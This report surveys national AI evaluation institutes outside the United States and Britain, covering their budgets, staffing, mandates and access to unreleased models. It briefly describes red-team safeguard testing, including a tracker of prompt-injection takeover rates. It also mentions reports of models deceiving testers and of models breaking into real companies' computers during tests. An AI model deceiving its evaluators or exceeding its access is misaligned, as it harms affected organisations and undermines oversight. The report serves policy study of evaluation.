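# National bodies that evaluate advanced AI models outside the United States and United Kingdom, and whether such evaluation is becoming a task of the state

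## What state evaluation of AI models is, and how it began

A state evaluation body is a publicly funded organisation that a government or the European Union has assigned to test advanced AI models or to work out how to test them. Most are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes, both abbreviated to AISI. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have since set up similar bodies, and the European Commission has an AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Most of these bodies belong to an international network formed in 2024.

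Governments began testing AI models later than the companies that build them, and those companies still do much of the testing. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside both the developer and the state, also test models, usually with the developer's consent. A government could in principle leave evaluation entirely to market actors, meaning developers, third-party evaluators, auditors, insurers and corporate customers. Whether it should do so depends partly on what the tests are for.

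### What the tests measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026 these models included OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the list changes every few months. Developers train such a model on a very broad range of material rather than for one job, so they cannot tell from its design what it can do and have to test it.

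A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially of abilities that would be dangerous if misused. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that grew into the first institute, said in its first progress report that a model approaching human skill at writing software could add to cyber threats, and that one getting better at modelling biology could add to biological threats. To test for the cyber threat, an evaluator might build a copy of a small company's network, leave a known flaw in it, give the model a command line and tell it to fetch a particular file. The evaluator runs the exercise many times and records how often the model succeeds, how much help it has, and how far it gets when it fails.

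A safeguard evaluation tests how well measures to prevent misuse work. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them. The evaluator tries to get past both, for instance by asking a forbidden question about a toxin in many disguised forms. Late in 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published a tracker of such tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch reporting, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The tracker also measured how often an attacker could take over a model within 15 attempts by hiding instructions in the content it processes. The rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

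Testing a model's capabilities and testing its safeguards require different versions of the model. If a model refuses to attack a network, evaluators cannot tell whether it is able to, so they want the safeguards off when they test capabilities. To test safeguards, they need the version that users will get. Evaluators do not need permission to test an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are public and anyone can run it. Attackers can also remove such a model's safeguards, so the capability result matters more. To test a closed model before release, an outside body needs the developer's permission, which is called pre-deployment access.

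### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with initial funding of £100 million. The taskforce described itself as a start-up inside government. It argued that technical evaluations were critical to managing AI risk, and that a neutral third party had to develop them, or else AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, adopted the phrase. This is a reason not to leave evaluation to developers alone, but it doesn't show that the state should do it, because a private laboratory with no stake in the result could be as neutral as a ministry.

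Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The release of ChatGPT had been a recent surprise, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called it "a Sputnik moment". The institute began as a way for the government to learn what AI developments were coming. Ministers gave it no power over the companies, but its scope was very wide. The government's launch statement, which Infosecurity Magazine reproduced, promised tests before and after release for everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing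 control of AI completely.

The UK AI Safety Institute relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Its *Fourth progress report* records that 11 countries and the leading developers, among them Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. The agreement had no statutory basis. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and in its third progress report it announced that it had begun testing models before release. Three months later it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it relied on.

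In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Observers took this as a sign that the institute would limit itself to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not address algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. It stayed in the same department and still had no regulatory powers.

### The American centre and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which writes technical standards and does not regulate. The institute received $10 million in March 2024. That August it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it the same kind of voluntary access to models that the British institute had.

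The Trump administration kept the body and changed its purpose. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, though the centre would continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would stay where it was and be industry's main government contact for testing.

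In October 2026 CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed an executive order of 29 September which, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out the centre's mandate. CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by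 foreign governments". Foreign institutes that cooperate with CAISSI on testing are therefore dealing with a body whose government also expects it to resist their rules.

### The American position in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre, still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* noted that it had already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities. CAISI therefore had agreements with at least five large developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gave the agency's own count of more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, but did not name the models. NIST added that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed,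 that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and that experts from other agencies could take part.

A second channel, which largely bypasses CAISI, opened that summer. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. As part of that process, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or clearance.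 The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security are responsible for the design, while Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of those they must consult.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests measure offensive cyber capability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, which leaves biological and chemical risks to CAISI's separate agreements. Five weeks later the text was still secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish results or disclose whether a company had taken part. Little else is public beyond a voluntary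 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company had submitted Astra and that the process had been "productive".

CAISI also published less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, reported that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and added that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The halt may not have been complete, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. An assessment of a Chinese model that anyone can download is much less sensitive to publish than one of an unreleased American model, though neither article draws that distinction.

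The centre is small, and its leadership has been unstable. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's according to the Associated Press. Transformer reported a smaller gap, with the British institute having almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

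CAISI's influence is harder to measure. In the first half of 2026 the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI release before approving it, so the American government evidently can intervene. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before the controls, but Transformer concluded that its findings had mattered little compared with the views of people close to the president. That is one outlet's interpretation of closed-door events. The White House has since moved to bring the centre's leaders closer to the decisions. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October a White House official cited poor coordination with Commerce as a reason. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that political staff would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expected it to gain prominence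 and perhaps money.

### Four activities under one word

People use "evaluation" for at least four different activities, and much of the confusion about what a country's institute does comes from failing to distinguish them. For cars in the US, one agency does these jobs together. The Associated Press describes how the road safety agency drives cars into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes the national standards. For AI, different bodies often do these jobs, or nobody does them.

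Testing a model means running a set of tests on a particular system and reporting the result. NIST says CAISI did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

Writing test methods means working out what makes a test sound. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps on their own), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking went through will pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way, so someone has to devise a test that examines every step. This work also includes building tools such as Inspect, a software package for running evaluations that the British institute released for general use in May 2024. An institute can do useful work of this kind for years without working with an unreleased model.

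Setting standards means agreeing on which risks developers and testers in general should test for, how they should protect a system, and what they should write down. NIST helps industry draw up voluntary standards. Enforcing rules means compelling a particular company to hand over a model, fix a fault or pay a fine. The EU's AI Office has legal powers of this kind, but the British institute and CAISSI do not. A minister who announces that a country will "evaluate frontier AI" may mean any of the four.

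### Five questions

A founding announcement is therefore not enough to show whether evaluation has become a function of the state, as aircraft certification has. This report uses five questions of its own to help judge this. No government or institute has adopted them as a test.

1. Is there a standing public body with money and staff? A committee that meets twice a year does not count, nor does a budget line without people who can run a test. Britain plainly has such a body. The United States has one too, on a budget that has stayed at $10 million while the models have changed beyond recognition.
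2. Does its mandate cover testing frontier models? Some institutes have a remit for research, advice or standards, and others test the AI products that local firms build on top of foreign models. Those may be sensible priorities, but they are a different job.
3. Does it obtain models before release, and by what right? A body may hold a legal right to a model, a signed agreement, or only an informal promise. The British and American bodies test before release because developers consent, and a developer that consents can also stop.
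4. Does it produce findings of its own? A body that repeats the developer's figures adds little to them. Findings need not be public to count, since a government can act on a secret report, but nobody outside can check the quality of a secret report, and the American centre has been moving in that direction.
5. Must anyone act on them? In Britain and the United States nobody has to. Developers may fix what an institute finds, and officials may listen.

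A country may meet these criteria in a different order. For example, a regulator can have the power to fine a developer over a test result but lack the engineers to run the test.

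## National bodies in Asia, the Pacific, Canada and other countries outside Europe

The institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia have documented little work like the British institute's tests of unreleased frontier models. Japan's institute has mostly written guidance and helped to draft standards, Canada's supports research, and the Indian government wants its institute to study AI with Indian data and in Indian languages. But in July 2026 Japan's cabinet assigned its institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. That spring, the institute had about 30 staff and, by the government's own account, could not yet test a model itself.

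### Japan's institute and its guides

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023. It was set up in February 2024, three months after the British and American launches. Its secretariat works inside the IPA, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, so the institute is not a separate agency. The initials stood for Information-technology Promotion Agency, but an overview by J-AISI (2026), dated 1 July, gives the name as Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in the institute, and the Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for it. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

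This arrangement gives the institute contacts across the government but also slows it down. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. The report adds that the institute's layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly, and that restrictions on civil servants' terms of employment make it harder to recruit AI specialists, who are already scarce.

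The Cabinet Office's paper on strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), lists the institute's tasks so far: researching safety evaluation and developing criteria for it, studying how to carry it out, and cooperating with foreign institutes. The list does not include testing particular models. The institute's annual report defines AI safety broadly, covering fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. Britain moved away from such a broad scope when it renamed its institute in 2025.

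The institute's main products are two guides for companies. One explains which aspects of an AI system to evaluate, who should do it and when. The institute revised it on 7 July 2026 (J-AISI, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要*, 2026). The other covers red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points, and gives detailed procedures that the institute developed on a prototype. J-AISI has also published a guidebook on data quality, a framework for responding to AI incidents and a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. All of these help companies test and manage their own systems, and may be useful to a hospital or bank that is introducing an AI product. They don't provide the government with information about any particular frontier model.

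Much of the institute's other work concerns standards. Members of its standards team serve as secretaries in the international committee on AI standards, including in the group drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for checking whether AI systems meet set requirements. More than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. In October 2025 the institute started a project with outside organisations to build shared safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing systems.

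In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool, with its source code and datasets, so that companies could apply the two guides without first devising their own tests. The annual report presents the tool as J-AISI's own development, but the Cabinet Office writes that the institute hired NEC and other contractors to build a tool that checks for harmful output, apparently the same one, and published it under its own name. J-AISI also supplied foreign governments, under its own name, with a dataset that the National Institute of Informatics had made for improving the safety of Japanese-language models.

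The Cabinet Office concludes that the institute has not been able to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself because it lacks people and money. The institute does not direct the national laboratories that have the expertise, and it does not check models for back doors or deliberate manipulation. As a result, according to the Cabinet Office, it has produced only guides for companies. The Cabinet Office is arguing for a bigger institute, so it has a reason to understate the current one's work, and "only" is unfair to the work on standards. But J-AISI's annual report supports the central point, since it lists the evaluation of frontier models among its plans and not among its results.

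### Japan's change of mandate in 2026

The push for expansion began on 19 December 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 staff, as many as the British institute had. The same day, a subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party published more detailed proposals, which the Cabinet Office paper reproduces. The subcommittee wanted to double the staff to 60 immediately, with secondments from every ministry and salaries above civil-service levels. Its stated aim was for developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them.

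The government soon increased the institute's funding, from ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion in the one for fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, the 2025 sum is nearly six times the American centre's annual budget. However, it is a one-off, and the Cabinet Office notes that a stable source of funding still has to be worked out.

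Most of the listed uses of the money continue the institute's earlier work. It will develop ways to check what models write in Japanese, and produce guidelines and checking tools for AI agents. It will also pay AIST, a national research institute for industrial technology, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The only item on frontier models is a preparatory study of how to test them in advance, as a step towards a dedicated testbed.

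Staff numbers have grown more slowly than funding. J-AISI had grown from about 23 people to 31 by April 2026, including some who also hold posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, another national research institute. Other ministries were to lend 13 officials between April and July. The Cabinet Office planned to assign five of them to data quality, certification and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, and three to AI security and national security. The rest would handle administration, foreign relations and a survey of how people use AI. The institute was recruiting researchers and engineers separately.

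The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets a target of 60 staff for the institute in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the number the prime minister asked for. The institute must build an environment for testing models before it can begin evaluations. The subjects listed in the roadmap are deepfakes, copyright infringement and the making of chemical and biological weapons, which call for very different expertise. Judging whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent takes chemists and security officials with access to secret information, while copyright infringement is a matter for lawyers. Experts and officials whom the Cabinet Office consulted in March advised it to set priorities that match the institute's resources, but the roadmap does not appear to do so yet. The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security-clearance system to protect sensitive information, and any serious testing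 for weapons would require such protection.

By May the institute was describing its purpose in new terms. In the talk *AISIの活動紹介*, its director, Murakami (村上, 2026), said the overall aim was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. She listed three supporting roles for the institute: helping trustworthy AI products to spread, strengthening Japanese industry through international standards, and deterring events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property. Here testing serves adoption as well as security, on the assumption that people will use AI more readily if they trust it.

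The formal change came two months later. Japan had adopted its first AI Basic Plan, the government's general programme for AI, only in December 2025, but by June 2026 it had drafted a replacement. Computer Weekly reported that regulators were then trying to deal with frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic says can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The cabinet approved the new plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

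The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits the government to "the proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter events that threaten national security. It assigns J-AISI to collect information on the cybersecurity performance of AI models and to evaluate it. The government promises to recruit more technical specialists and prepare the necessary testing environment, though the passage on staffing gives no target number. The government also undertakes to use frontier models to search for weaknesses in its critical systems, so it needs to know what these models can do for defence as well as what attackers might do with them.

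The Japanese government has also committed to setting up mechanisms for incorporating evaluation results into the rules, guidelines and operations of the ministries concerned.

Developers would still be under no obligation. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* points out that J-AISI is not a regulator and issues neither fines nor approvals. The government says its approach under the AI Act of 2025 is to encourage businesses to take voluntary steps. The institute is to give technical help with government inquiries under Article 16 of that act, for example into deepfakes or discrimination in hiring, but it will not conduct them itself. This could change, because the government also promises in the July plan to keep the act under review as models become more capable.

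J-AISI has one documented agreement with a frontier developer, a memorandum of cooperation it signed with Anthropic in October 2025. The Cabinet Office paper lists the main items as sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks together, and exchanging views on the technology's direction. These do not include access to unreleased models. However, the Cabinet Office intends the institute to evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda, once the testing environment exists.

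Some signs suggest that the institute is reorganising for its new job. In March its secretariat had six teams, none with "evaluation" in its name. The chart in the July overview shows three, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. This is a change to the organisation chart, and J-AISI has yet to publish its own evaluation of a frontier model.

### Singapore

The Cabinet Office sorts national approaches into three types. Britain and the United States have built testing capacity inside government, while the EU and France rely on law and enforcement. The Cabinet Office describes the third group, Singapore, Canada and South Korea, as using open-source software and the research community to produce guidance that companies can apply. This classification is rough but fits Singapore fairly well.

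The Singapore AI Safety Institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that Nanyang Technological University opened in June 2022. The centre became the institute in May 2024. It still belongs to the university and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital economy and media. It receives S$10 million a year, somewhat less than the American centre.

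A university suits a body that develops test methods, because it already employs researchers and can publish without asking a ministry to approve each result. It seems less suited to handling unreleased models or details of biological threats, which requires secure rooms and people with security clearances. Singapore could make special arrangements for such work, but its choice of a university as host suggests that its government was thinking first of research.

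Much of the institute's visible output comes from work with other countries. It has published detailed reports on two of the International Network's joint testing exercises, one on evaluating models in different languages and the other on AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority also hosts an international red-teaming challenge, to which J-AISI took staff from Japanese security firms in January 2026. Such a contest trains people to attack AI systems and lets small countries learn from one another cheaply, but it does not give the Singaporean government a regular assessment of the newest models.

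### South Korea

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, when it co-hosted the AI summit in Seoul, and opened it that November. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government research organisation, and has its offices in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. The original plan was for at least 30 staff and a provisional annual budget of 10 billion to 20 billion won (roughly US$7 million to 14 million).

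Edaily (이데일리, 2026), in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, reported on 28 September that only six of the institute's staff did technical evaluation, and that its budget and computing power fell far short of those in Britain, the United States and Japan. Computing power matters because evaluators need their own hardware to run an open-weight model.

Edaily's headline compares South Korea's six evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, but these figures probably count different kinds of staff. The Japanese Cabinet Office also gives a British figure of about 200, but says this covers all staff, of whom 90 are specialists. By that count, the British institute has 15 times as many specialists as South Korea has evaluators, rather than 33 times. The American figure is also uncertain, since J-AISI's annual report puts the staff at about 60, nearly twice Edaily's number. All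 of these sources still support the newspaper's main point. Six people can run a standard set of tests on a new model, but they can hardly cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and the strength of safeguards for several developers that each release models every few months.

South Korea's position also shows why a total headcount can mislead. An institute of 30 people might include policy researchers, administrators and staff who deal with foreign governments. Their work may be necessary, but whether the state can test a frontier model depends on the rest of the staff.

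On 8 and 9 October 2026, the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, attended by about 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, reported that the South Korean side presented its policy research, its model evaluation, and its red teaming of systems that handle images or sound as well as text. Although South Korea has few evaluators and less money than Japan, it already has model-testing work to present, while Japan is still preparing to test models itself.

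### Canada

Canada announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute in April 2024 and founded it that November, with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the federal department for innovation, science and economic development. It works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that brings together scientists from many universities.

An average of C$10 million a year would not pay for a large government laboratory, but it can fund a lot of research through grants, particularly in a country with strong university AI groups. The institute's best-documented project is the Alignment Project, an international research fund it announced with the British institute in July 2025. The Cabinet Office puts the fund at about ¥3 billion, or some £15 million at the paper's exchange rate. It supports research on how to keep advanced AI under control and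 acting in line with human values.

Such research is related to evaluation but has a different purpose. An evaluator may find that a model deceives its testers. An alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, tries to work out why this happens and how to prevent it. If the research succeeds, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing, so there is a good argument for governments to fund it jointly. But to learn whether a model due for release next month can plan a cyberattack, the Canadian government would still need its own evaluators or results from another country's institute.

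Canada has also tried involving a private firm in checking AI. According to J-AISI's annual report, the Standards Council of Canada, which oversees national standards, and the accounting firm EY carried out a pilot assessment in the financial sector. The pilot dealt with how organisations manage the AI they use, not with the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. A country can divide the work this way, with public money for basic research and private assessors for ordinary commercial uses.

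### India

Before deciding what its AI safety institute should do, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology met Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with industry associations, the Indian Institutes of Technology and civil-society groups, on 7 October 2024. After the meeting, the ministry planned an institute that would concentrate on setting standards, identifying risks and detecting harm, and would not regulate. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025.

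The institute follows what the government calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre coordinates projects that universities and other partners carry out. Its initial budget could draw on ₹20 crore (200 million rupees, or roughly US$2 million) from the government's IndiaAI Mission, and possibly more from other parts of the same programme. This is a very small sum for a country of India's size, but it excludes the salaries and computers that partner universities already pay for.

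The Indian mandate differs from the others in its focus on India itself. The government wants the institute to promote domestic research that draws on Indian datasets and reflects the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. A developer that tests its safeguards mainly in English may not notice that they fail in Tamil or Marathi, and a model may show caste prejudice that an American test would not cover. An Indian institute is better placed than a British one to find such faults, and it can often do so using the public version of a model.

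Testing models in local languages requires different people and different access from testing them for dangerous capabilities. A body can be good at finding bias in Hindi without being able to tell whether a frontier model can hack a power company. Japan is trying to do both, through its work on Japanese-language output and its new security mandate. India has given priority to local-language testing, which foreign developers and institutes are likely to neglect.

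India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the International Network held its fifth meeting there, but India is not a member of the network. J-AISI counts ten members as of July 2026: the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

### Australia

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, two years after the British launch. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, which is less than Canada or Singapore spends. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force.

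Australia, like Britain, placed the institute inside a ministry, while Singapore's and South Korea's are in research organisations. The Australian staff are therefore close to the officials who would act on their findings. But the institute's budget is so small that it will have to choose between building a testing team and advising the rest of the government on tests done by others. It has existed for less than a year, so a lack of published evaluations is not yet evidence of failure.

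The Australian case also shows why institutes should not be counted by their governments' international commitments. Australia was among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes, but it did not announce its own institute until 18 months later.

### Kenya, China and countries outside the network

Kenya joined the network before Australia had an institute and is the only African member, but it has not announced details of an institute of its own. Its officials take part in international discussions, and J-AISI lists Kenya among the countries with which it exchanged views in the year to March 2026. This does not amount to a working evaluation body, but it may be a reasonable first step for a country with few AI researchers, since it can learn about tests before paying for any.

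J-AISI also met AI safety specialists from Malaysia and Malta. These meetings show that people in both countries are working on AI safety, but not that either government has set up an institute.

China, Brazil and Israel are not among the network's ten members either. China is by far the most important absence, because its companies develop frontier models, many of them open-weight. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Because its members are existing organisations, it is hard to say which of their budgets, staff and tests should count as a national body's.

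At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the Chinese government published an action plan on the global governance of AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. The Cabinet Office describes its purpose as promoting safe and inclusive use of AI, with support for developing countries. The organisation would be a diplomatic forum led by China, and the proposal would not require Chinese developers to give their models to a public evaluator before release.

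### The five questions, country by country

An empty cell in the table means the answer is unknown, not "no". The column on access to unreleased models has the most empty cells. Governments readily announce budgets and host institutions but seldom disclose what a developer has agreed to show them.

| Country | Is there a standing body with money and staff? | Does its mandate cover testing frontier models? | Does it obtain models before release, and by what right? | Does it produce findings of its own? | Must anyone act on them? |
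|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes: 31 staff in April 2026, ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | Yes, since July 2026 | Memorandum with Anthropic on information and tools; no agreed access among its main items | Guides and a testing tool; its own tests of frontier models still planned | Not developers; the government plans to feed results into ministries' rules and guidelines |
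| Singapore | Yes: S$10 million a year, at a university | | | Reports on joint tests with other institutes | |
| South Korea | Yes: six technical evaluators in September 2026 | | | | |
| Canada | Yes: C$50 million over five years | | | | |
| India | A small centre with partner institutions; up to ₹20 crore at first | Mainly standards, risk identification and research on Indian data | | | No: the government chose standards over regulation |
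| Australia | Yes: A$29.9 million over four years | | | | |
| Kenya | Network member; no details of an institute announced | | | | |

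## The national institutes of Germany and France

Germany and France have each assembled an institute from existing public agencies. AISI Deutschland began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 and so far consists of parts of two federal authorities. The French institute, INESIA, dates from February 2025 and joins four public bodies, which have agreed on eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Building on existing agencies saves time because they already have offices and staff. But the institute also starts with the skills and duties of those agencies, and testing frontier models was not the main job of any of them.

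### From the June decision to the August launch

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the German government endorsed a statement supporting AI safety institutes. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the decision to found a German institute came more than two years after that commitment. In the meantime, Kira, a German centre that studies AI risks, used the parliament's lobby register to call for an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), said in its *2026 International AI Safety Report published* that other major AI nations were a step ahead and that Germany needed an institute to advise the government continuously. Then the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos made the need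 for an institute urgent.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up the institute. The council consists of ministers and security officials and is led by the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose government created it in 2025 to respond quickly to crises. The institute's aim was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had previously done this work.

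Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, promised world-class experts who would quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government on them. The government planned to start more modestly, with a "virtual" institution that would use the structures and expertise of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, according to *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* from the German financial newswire dpa-AFX. The government would look for a site later and gave no date.

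Pralle and colleagues report that by early August a spokesperson for the digital ministry had said this core was already working and in contact with the French and British institutes and the EU's AI Office. On 31 August the digital and interior ministries announced the launch in a joint statement, without a press event. The launch came twelve weeks after the decision, which is fast for a government, but the first phase did not require a new organisation, a new law or, as far as the announcements show, new staff.

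### How the two agencies divide the work

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, and the institute's two founding agencies divide these responsibilities. The BSI handles security, which dpa-AFX explained at the launch as protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, handles safety, which concerns unintended faults. dpa-AFX gave the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour on an X-ray.

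All of these examples concern ordinary products. The dangers of frontier models fit the division less well, and dpa-AFX conceded that the line is not always clear, citing recent cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' computers during tests. The developers had not planned the break-ins, which makes them safety failures, but they were also cyberattacks, which belong to security. Using a model to make a biological weapon is misuse, which would make it a matter for the BSI, but the BSI's expertise is in computers rather than pathogens. Pralle and colleagues report that the main German proposals would have the institute cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of control over AI systems. For this work, the institute would need experts whom neither founding agency obviously has.

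The institute's formal tasks are broad enough for this. They include evaluating capable models, analysing their effects on security and advising the federal government. The ministries also want it to assess the opportunities of AI and share security-relevant findings with companies and civil society.

AISI Deutschland has no regulatory powers, and the BSI has said that the institute will not supervise markets either. However, the two agencies that founded it and are supposed to run it together are both regulators, and they are also partners in enforcement. In July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's Federal Network Agency, announced its key role in applying the EU's AI Act in Germany, and the federal states may give it further powers to supervise AI systems. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security. In a statement to parliament in March, the BSI (2026) welcomed close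 links between the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance and its own technical expertise.

Pralle and colleagues point out that if a developer voluntarily shares information with the institute, the Federal Network Agency might use it to ask the European Commission to act against the company. They suggest that the institute should give its founding agencies only general findings about frontier risks, and nothing confidential about a particular developer. That would be hard while the institute consists of those same agencies.

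### The dispute over scope

Germans who want the institute disagree about what it should study. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants a specialist laboratory for threats to national security. Researchers at DFKI want an institute that also looks at how AI affects people at work, in hospitals and in their dealings with the state.

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) lists four subjects for the laboratory: offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Its staff would test current and forthcoming models under controlled conditions, study safeguards, and report regularly to the chancellery and the ministries concerned. They would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the authorities already responsible for them, and would stay out of industrial policy, such as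 the expansion of data centres. Bitkom argues that these limits would protect the institute's technical reputation and help it resist political capture.

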